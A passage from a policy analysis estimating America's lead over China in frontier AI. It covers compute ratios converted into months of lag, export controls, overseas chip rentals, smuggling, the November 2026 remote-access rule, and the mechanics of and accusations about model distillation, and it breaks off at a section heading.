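Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reaches a similar result using customs records. It finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025. The ratio is only about three to one because an old or deliberately weakened chip counts as much as a new one. The Institute for Progress estimates an American advantage of 21 to 49 times, but this covers only chips made in 2026 and assumes that none reach China by export or smuggling.

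### Converting the ratio into months

A simple model turns these ratios into time. Suppose that a leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year and that a follower always has 1/R as much. The follower has as much today as the leader had T years ago, when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of g^T. So g^T = R, and

T = ln R / ln g

If R is 11 and effective compute grows fourfold a year, the lag is about 21 months. If it grows twelvefold, the lag is about 12 months. The follower has the same share of the leader's compute in both cases, but the leader passes through each level of capability faster in the second.

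Twelvefold growth is more realistic than fourfold, because fourfold growth would mean that methods hardly improve. McGuire puts the growth in computing power for frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018, counting only hardware. If better methods also triple what each chip can achieve every year, effective compute grows twelve- to thirteenfold a year.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at twelvefold growth |
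|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3 | 10 months | 5 months |
| ChinaTalk | Compute of the rest of the world and of China, with rented chips | 6 | 16 months | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | Compute delivered to each country since 2022 | 7 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Total compute, April 2026 | 9–12 | 19–22 months | 11–12 months |
| Anthropic | Compute each side can use under tighter controls | 11 | 21 months | 12 months |
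| McGuire | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026, high case for Huawei | 25 | 28 months | 16 months |
| Institute for Progress | Compute made in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21–49 | 26–34 months | 15–19 months |

At twelvefold growth, the estimates of each side's total compute give a lag of 9 to 12 months, which barely reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range. Only the ratios for new production give a longer lag. Those ratios would apply to the whole stock of chips if American production kept growing much faster than Chinese supply and older chips wore out. That could happen within a few years if China got few American chips.

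The formula also gives the ratio needed for a given lead. A lead of 12 to 24 months requires a ratio between 4 and 16 if effective compute grows fourfold a year, and between 12 and 144 if it grows twelvefold. If AI then sped up research so much that two years of progress at the twelvefold rate fit into one, effective compute would grow 144-fold a year, and an advantage of 11 to 1 would give a lead of less than six months.

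This is awkward for Anthropic, which expects progress to accelerate and the lead to lengthen at the same time. Both can happen if most of the acceleration is American. If American effective compute grows twelvefold a year and Chinese effective compute only fourfold, an 11-to-1 advantage becomes 33 to 1 within a year. At the start of that year, China's backward-looking lag, which depends on how fast American compute has been growing, is 12 months. Its forward-looking lag, which depends on how fast Chinese compute will grow, is 21 months. By the end of the year, the two lags are 17 and 30 months. Anthropic's scenario, in which China matches the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030, requires a similar gap in growth rates or a much larger advantage in chips.

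### Companies, customers and methods

National compute totals can mislead because individual companies train the models. Huxiu cites estimates by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have compute equal to about 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's Seed team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. At twelvefold growth, the formula puts ByteDance eight months behind and DeepSeek at least 17 months behind. But CAISI found in spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by eight months. The compute estimates are for a later date than the test, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of at least nine months.

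China could also pool its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* discusses a scenario in which a Chinese national project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company has 15% to 20%. At twelvefold growth, that gap would be worth only two to three months. So far China's sites are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028. It now has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

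American companies also have many more customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate. If an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese rival, but uses two thirds of them to serve customers while the rival uses one third, the American company's advantage in research and training is only five to one. At twelvefold growth, that reduces the rival's lag from 11 months to eight.

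But revenue from serving customers pays for the next generation of chips. According to Chan's testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Microsoft put about $80 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years. A company that gives up customers to train a better model may catch up this year but have fewer chips next year.

The ratios in the table also leave out differences in how well each side uses its chips. If Chinese methods got twice as much out of each chip as American methods did, an advantage of 11 to 1 would shrink to 5.5 to 1, and the lag at twelvefold growth would fall from 12 months to eight. If they got half as much, the lag would rise to 15 months. The second case is more plausible than the official specifications of Chinese chips suggest. The Ascend 910C's specifications give it about three quarters of an H100's processing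 power, but McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well.

Finally, the formula assumes that a follower needs as much compute as the leader did for each advance. In practice, a Chinese lab can read published research, start from an open-weight model or train on the outputs of an American one. Each of these reduces the compute it needs to reach a given level of capability.

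### The measured lag is shorter

Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out in July, and V4 Pro was eight months behind in spring. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, those lags correspond to an American advantage of between three and five to one. Every estimate of the American advantage in total processing power is higher than that. Chinese labs have therefore done better than their compute alone would predict, unless effective compute grows much faster than twelvefold a year.

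Rented chips explain some of the difference. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that rented chips could add more than 60% to the compute China owns. At twelvefold growth a year, a 60% increase takes about two months off the lag. With ChinaTalk's ratio of six to one, which includes rented chips, the formula gives nine months, close to the eight months CAISI found for V4 Pro. It is also close to the lag behind Mythos Preview, which no Chinese model is known to have matched eight months after its announcement.

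The rest could come from better methods, from putting a larger share of chips into training or from copying American models. The measured lag doesn't show how much each cause contributes, but the policies Anthropic wants would affect them differently. If rented chips and distillation account for most of the difference, blocking both could raise the lag to the roughly 12 months that the formula gives for a ratio of 11 to 1. The same policies would achieve less if Chinese labs have better methods or put a larger share of their chips into training.

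### Can better methods replace chips?

Scarcity does seem to have directed Chinese research towards saving compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the American controls of October 2022, Chinese research put more emphasis on compressing models, running them more efficiently and fine-tuning them by changing only a few parameters. But ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls and redirected AI research everywhere, so the controls' effect is hard to isolate.

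Most of these techniques reduce the computing resources needed to adapt or run a finished model. They free chips for training, but they don't directly reduce the resources needed to train a frontier model. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods. When American labs adopt a published method, they get the same percentage gain on a much larger stock of chips, so the ratio between the two sides doesn't change.

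With a method that doubles the value of every chip, a lab needs half as many chips for a given model, so Anthropic is only half right to call better methods a "multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". But such a method stops helping the follower catch up once the leader has it too. Its effect on the lead depends on how long a Chinese lab can keep it to itself, and labs that publish their work give up most of that time.

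The low prices that people often cite as evidence of Chinese efficiency had become less convincing by December. Huxiu reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests and scored 42 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. Prices include profit margins, so they measure efficiency only roughly. Still, if China had a large advantage in efficiency, it would be hard to explain why GLM-5.4 cost five times as much to use and scored lower.

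### Training on Huawei chips

Reports that Z.ai trained an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on Huawei chips also challenge Anthropic's argument. If the reports are right, a Chinese lab can build a competitive model without Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a similar claim by Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones.

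Earlier attempts had gone badly. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames much of the difficulty of working with Ascend chips on Huawei's CANN software, which has been used and tested far less than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but accepts that they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

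A successful training run on Huawei chips would show that Chinese engineers can overcome the software problem, but it would be weak evidence about the chip shortage, because a single run needs only a small part of the supply. Meituan's 50,000 accelerators equal about 3% of the Ascend chips that Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The shortage has more effect on how many such runs and experiments all the Chinese labs together can do, and on how many people can then use the resulting models.

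But wider use of Huawei's Ascend chips could improve them, which would attract more users. Every lab that trains on the chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, and Nvidia improved its software in much the same way. Epoch thinks this process has started in China and could make Huawei's chips more useful than their specifications suggest.

### Do the controls build up Huawei?

Critics think export controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that China will develop its own chips more effectively if it is cut off from American ones. Huawei has gained customers. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the four million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's share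 was 55%, down from the 95% it claimed before the sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's share fell to zero in 2026, while Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60%.

Market share shows who supplies China's chips rather than how much compute China has. If Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips. Huawei's revenue growth is better evidence that China's chip industry is expanding, but Nvidia is expanding too, from a base more than 20 times as large.

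Bernstein Research, cited by Forkast, expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed its total demand by 2028, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. These forecasts could both be right, because Chinese companies may want to buy far fewer chips than they would need to match American labs. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times its output in 2026, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

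Restrictions on chips give Huawei customers and money that would otherwise go to Nvidia, while restrictions on equipment and memory limit what Huawei can do with them. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when Washington enforces the chip rules and neglects the equipment rules. Anthropic observes that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls. This shows that China already wanted independence, but the controls may still have affected its pace. Earlier research that Jin and colleagues cite found that such restrictions had encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology.

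How much this matters depends on the timescale, as Ding argued in ChinAI. Epoch does not expect China to build its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to get around the limits of its lithography, but the first Ascend chip with this design is not due until 2030. These developments are unlikely to reduce an American lead in 2028, but they could reduce it during the 2030s.

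## Chinese access to American chips

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented more than two thirds of their compute, and most of it was American. In January 2026 the US government made some legal purchases easier, and in November it began to restrict rentals. How much the new restrictions slow Chinese labs depends on how much compute companies got through each channel and how easily they can switch between channels.

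### Licensed sales

Until January 2026, the US government's default was to refuse any licence to sell China a chip as good as Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, replaced that default with case-by-case decisions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

To qualify for the easier treatment, a chip must stay within limits on its total processing performance (TPP) and on how fast it can read its memory. TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the limit is 21,000. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000, so the B200 doesn't qualify.

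The seller has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an American laboratory has to test samples of the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The number of units of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China, which would increase the total compute of Chinese companies, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by almost a fifth.

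Actual sales seem to have been far lower. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero, which would be impossible if hundreds of thousands of H200s had arrived. The cap still shows how much a change in licensing could add without a change in the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that H200 sales would help China build better frontier models and that the conditions would be hard to enforce.

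### Smuggling

The best-known smuggling case, the $2.5 billion Supermicro one that Anthropic cites, has led to charges but no convictions. If a server costs about $40,000 for each H100 in it, $2.5 billion buys roughly 60,000 H100s. That is about 2% of China's compute by ChinaTalk's estimate, but enough to train a flagship model.

The total is probably many times larger. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the same power would provide more compute. A million H100s is over a third of ChinaTalk's total for all channels, so either smuggling is one of China's main sources of compute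 or one of the two estimates is far from correct.

Prices give a rough idea of scarcity. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. A rising price means buyers want more chips than smugglers can deliver, but it doesn't measure how many get through.

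### Renting abroad

Renting was legal because of an interpretation that BIS adopted in 2009 and confirmed in 2014. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, BIS held that a company that provides computing power over a network is not exporting anything. But selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had required a licence since November 2023, as BIS reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So Alibaba could not buy restricted chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

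Chips located abroad became the largest channel of Chinese access in ChinaTalk's estimate, and at least one leading lab relied heavily on them. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), The Information found that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

### Chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking equipment affects the lead later than chips do. A rented chip can be used to train a model the same week, but a machine that SMIC buys today must be installed and tuned before it adds to the supply of Chinese chips.

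The United States also has less control over chipmaking equipment. It can decide alone who gets Nvidia's chips, but Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines. A study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in other countries had used unilateral American controls to win new Chinese customers. In such cases China still gets its machines and an American company loses the sale. The study recommended fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join in.

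Older chipmaking equipment has also proved more useful than American regulators expected. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that Huawei released a phone in September 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the American rules were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres. Anthropic therefore wants tighter rules on deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before ASML's best, and on their servicing. Limits on servicing are promising because they would also affect the machines China already has.

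### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule controls the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so it still applies if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Singapore.

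"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which KIberblick converts to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers owners that bought chips for other customers and later rent them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in these countries, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

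BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Before the rule was published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The Information linked the former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. Huang has since returned to his post.

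### Where the rule may fail

The threshold allows small rentals, but these hardly help a lab train a flagship model, because training requires tens of thousands of closely connected chips. A lab that wanted 50,000 H100s would need to rent from 67 data centres at the limit, and linking them for training would make them count as one. Serving customers is much easier to spread across sites, since each request can go to a different one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may move their training to China and serve users from abroad. The overseas chips would then free domestic ones for training, so the labs would lose less than one would expect from the amount of compute they rent.

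Chips already abroad are harder to control than new ones. Under the rule, a data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but not to one content with the chips it has.

The rule also depends on what suppliers know. A chip may pass through a manufacturer, a distributor and a data-centre owner before a customer uses it, and the customer's real parent company may be hard to identify. Online shops and social media companies are exempt when they use chips for recommendation systems, but the same chips can train a language model. To enforce that exemption, BIS would need to know what is running on the chips as well as who is renting them.

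So far, companies have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia had already told its partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing. After the rule appeared, sellers of Nvidia chips refused to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* reports that Nvidia also asked manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four of the five newly restricted countries. Some of this caution may fade once lawyers work out what the rule permits. It may also last, because companies that fear prosecution for past deals have a reason to avoid new ones. BIS makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

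### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would put control over remote access into law. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are behind the Senate version, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. In its early December review of the new rule, SemiAnalysis expected the bill to advance.

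The bill would still matter now that the rule is in force. The rule applies only to chip exports, while the Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as covering foreign access to computing hosted in the United States. A law would also be harder to undo. BIS issued the rule without Congress and is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress too.

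Congress may also act through the defence bill it passes every year, which often carries unrelated measures. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* reported that, as of 3 December, members were still weighing whether to add stricter chip controls to the bill.

### Delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, gave the first indication of how the rule might affect Chinese labs. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but was now aiming for the end of the year.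 The rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The Taiwanese reporter 陳 (2026) writes in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* ("Reuters: compute ban and anti-distillation measures delay Chinese AI models") that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027, and that Chinese data centres could not make up for the lost chips. Moonshot had rented more compute in Europe and planned to discuss training on Chinese chips. It had also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

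Z.ai's delay is weak evidence of the rule's effect. The company was already running late when the rule took effect, and one of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. Only the further slip into 2027, which is a forecast, would be due to the rule. Moonshot's estimate is also a forecast, and it depends on a complete loss of overseas compute. The European rentals suggest that Moonshot doesn't expect to lose all of it, though the rule applies in Europe too.

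Readers also can't judge the sources' motives. Someone at a Chinese lab might exaggerate the damage to excuse a late model or win help from Beijing, and a supporter of the controls might exaggerate it to show that they work. Reuters asked Z.ai for comment and got no immediate reply.

Some of the public evidence supports this. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because it was short of compute. Moonshot was therefore short of chips even while it could rent them freely. Z.ai did release a model, GLM-5.4, in late November, but it builds on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5.

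Renting a B300, a Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to The Business Times. At that price, the $150 million from the cancelled Indonesian deal would have paid for about 2,200 chips for a year. That is several times the rule's threshold but far fewer than a frontier training run needs, so losing this one deal would not explain a six-month delay.

The release dates will be a better test. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so on the same schedule K4 would arrive in January 2027. Even a delay until the summer would not prove that Moonshot's progress had halved, because K4 could improve on K3 by twice as much as K3 improved on K2.5.

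### The case against tightening

Tighter controls cost American companies and their partners money. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The loss will be smaller if other customers want the chips. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were already approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen by only 7% since October. If American labs take over the capacity, the rule will increase their compute as well as reducing China's.

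Enforcement is expensive too. Cloud companies have to find out who owns their customers, and BIS has to check data centres worldwide. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argued that limits on remote access would probably also slow innovation in the United States. Anthropic proposes bigger budgets for the enforcement agencies. Money will help with inspections, but a government can't inspect data centres abroad without the host countries' cooperation.

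That cooperation is uncertain. Malaysia and its neighbours have attracted data centres partly because of Chinese demand, and the new rule makes them apply for licences that most American allies don't need. *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, by a trade lawyer, argues that allies adopt controls only if they believe their own security requires them, and that many also lack the legal powers and staff to impose them. Washington can control chips without allies' agreement, because Nvidia needs American permission to export and data centres want Nvidia's products. Allied resistance is a more serious obstacle to controls on chipmaking equipment.

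The most far-reaching objection is that China will stop depending on American technology. As long as Chinese labs train on Nvidia chips, their engineers write software for Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers, and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply. Moonshot's plan to discuss training on Chinese chips suggests that the rule is already pushing labs towards Huawei. Anthropic replies by quoting an executive at a Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. He had an obvious interest in getting the chips, but his point is plausible, since Beijing wants its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply at some point. If AI becomes as powerful by 2028 as Anthropic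 expects, waiting until the 2030s to use it would make little sense.

### How long the controls must hold

A restriction on chips can increase the lag once or make it keep growing. Taking away the chips that China rents would add about two months once, based on King's estimate of their number. The lag would keep growing only if Chinese compute also increased more slowly than American compute from then on.

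Suppose that Chinese labs advance at a fraction v of the American speed. Every month then adds 1 − v months to the backward-looking lag, so the time until it reaches 12 months is

t = (12 − L) / (1 − v)

where L is the lag at the start. To connect v to chips, suppose again that American effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from more chips and threefold from better methods, and that Chinese methods improve equally fast. If Chinese effective compute grows by a factor of f, its relative speed is v = ln f / ln 12. The table starts from lags of eight and five months, which are roughly the measured lags of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

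| Yearly growth of Chinese compute | Chinese speed relative to American | Time to a 12-month lag, starting from 8 | Time to a 12-month lag, starting from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 61% | 10 months | 18 months |
| Doubles | 72% | 14 months | 25 months |
| Triples | 88% | 35 months | 60 months |
| Quadruples | 100% | never | never |

Moonshot's forecast of a doubled release interval would match the top row if each new model improved by as much as before. But for the whole country to slow that much, Chinese compute would have to almost stop growing. ChinaTalk's and King's estimates together imply that China would have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents without rented chips. Huawei's expected 2026 output would add half that amount in a year, and twice that output would double China's total, even without smuggling. The second and third rows are therefore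 more realistic, and they give an answer of between 10 months and about two years. The one-time loss of rented chips would shorten these times. With a doubling of compute, for example, they would fall from 14 and 25 months to about seven and 18.

If the rule starts to bind at its February 2027 deadline, the backward-looking lead could thus reach 12 months in 2028. A 24-month lead that year would require American progress to speed up much more than Chinese progress. Even in the top row, the lead would not grow from eight months to 24 until late 2029.

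Anthropic's scenario is easier to reach because it uses the forward-looking lag. When Chinese labs are slower, this lag is longer than the backward-looking lag, which is divided by v to get it. If the lag is eight months in February 2027 and Chinese compute then doubles every year, the backward-looking lag is 11 months in January 2028, and China matches that month's best American model 15 months later, in spring 2029. In the top row, China takes 27 months, until spring 2030. Both dates fit Anthropic's forecast of 2029 or 2030.

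But a forward-looking lead of 15 or 27 months also requires the controls to hold throughout those months. They would have to last more than two years after the February deadline, and past January 2029, when a new president takes office. American policy has rarely been that steady. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration then eased restrictions on H200 sales in January 2026 and restricted rentals in November.

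## Distillation, theft and open publication

A lab with a fraction of the leader's chips can avoid repeating some of the leader's work by training on the outputs of the leader's models, reading its papers, hiring its researchers or stealing its files. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the rapid advances of Chinese labs "in significant part" to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, better chip controls alone would not produce a lasting lead.

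### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. To distill a stronger model, a lab sends it many prompts, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model to make the good ones more probable. Training adjusts the weaker model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

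where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the stronger model's answer, and p_θ is the probability the weaker model gives that token. The loss is zero if the weaker model was certain to write the same answer, and it rises as that answer becomes less likely.

A lab that distills its own model can copy the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose, which contain far more information than the text alone. Outsiders usually get only the text. For this reason, scaling01 wrote that "real distillation" requires access to the model itself, but added that using a stronger model to judge a weaker one's answers can also count.

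Judging is valuable because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires tasks and a way to grade the attempts, and a stronger model can supply both. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader. *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?*, a blog post from the software company Maxim AI, objects that large-scale reinforcement learning is the most important part of training a frontier model and that nobody can distill it from outside. The follower does have to run the trial and error on its own chips, but it can start from a much better position. If its model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. With a stronger model that solves the problem half the time, it can get one from about two requests.

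DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its 2025 paper on its R1 model. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition and the second 73%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and worked better for smaller models, but that surpassing the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

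A model's outputs show how it responds to the prompts it receives, but they reveal little about its architecture, its training data or the experiments that failed. Distillation is unlikely to transfer skills that the prompts don't call on or that safeguards block. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses attention methods that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presents as the company's own. Moonshot could not have learned the parameter count or the methods from Claude's answers.

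The follower also needs compute, mainly for pretraining, when frontier models learn from tens of trillions of tokens. Even a trillion tokens of Claude's answers would be a small part of that, so distillation mostly replaces work done after pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining but had partly caught up in later stages. That is consistent with distillation, but also with a lab that was simply good at the later stages.

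### What American companies have disclosed

In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Later that month Anthropic published figures for three Chinese labs. In a June letter to senators and White House officials, it accused a fourth, Alibaba's Qwen lab, of distilling Claude, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

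| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers on censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | software engineering, reasoning by agents |

Anthropic was highly confident about who was behind the first three campaigns. It matched technical records to known people and infrastructure, including the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic described these records without publishing them, so outsiders can't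 check the attribution. Anthropic also cites supporting testimony from a former ByteDance researcher, who called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese labs from building their own data pipelines.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab learned. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 needed only 800,000 examples, so 3.4 million exchanges could be plenty to improve a model. But when an agent carries out a long task, each step may count as an exchange, so millions of exchanges may contain far fewer complete examples.

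### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, the White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs.

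Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Shen (2026) quoted him in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, along with AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". By scaling01's count, Fable 5 had launched on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That is still too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough for a last round of training on Fable 5's answers, especially for a lab that already had a system for collecting them. The dates therefore make it implausible that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, but they don't rule out that Fable 5 improved it. They also don't bear on Anthropic's claim that Moonshot distilled older Claude models.

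K3's uneven abilities are only weak evidence for or against the claim that it was distilled from American models. On a test of writing software exploits, it scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests and a lab that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. But K3 was also far behind in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. And Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models, which would be hard if the safeguards blocked everything useful.

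Beijing had already called similar American claims "entirely baseless" in April, according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). After Kratsios's accusation, China's Commerce Ministry complained of a "double standard" and promised to defend Chinese interests against any sanctions. It argued that the short time between American and Chinese releases counted against the charge, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the statement, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

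### How much of China's progress is distillation?

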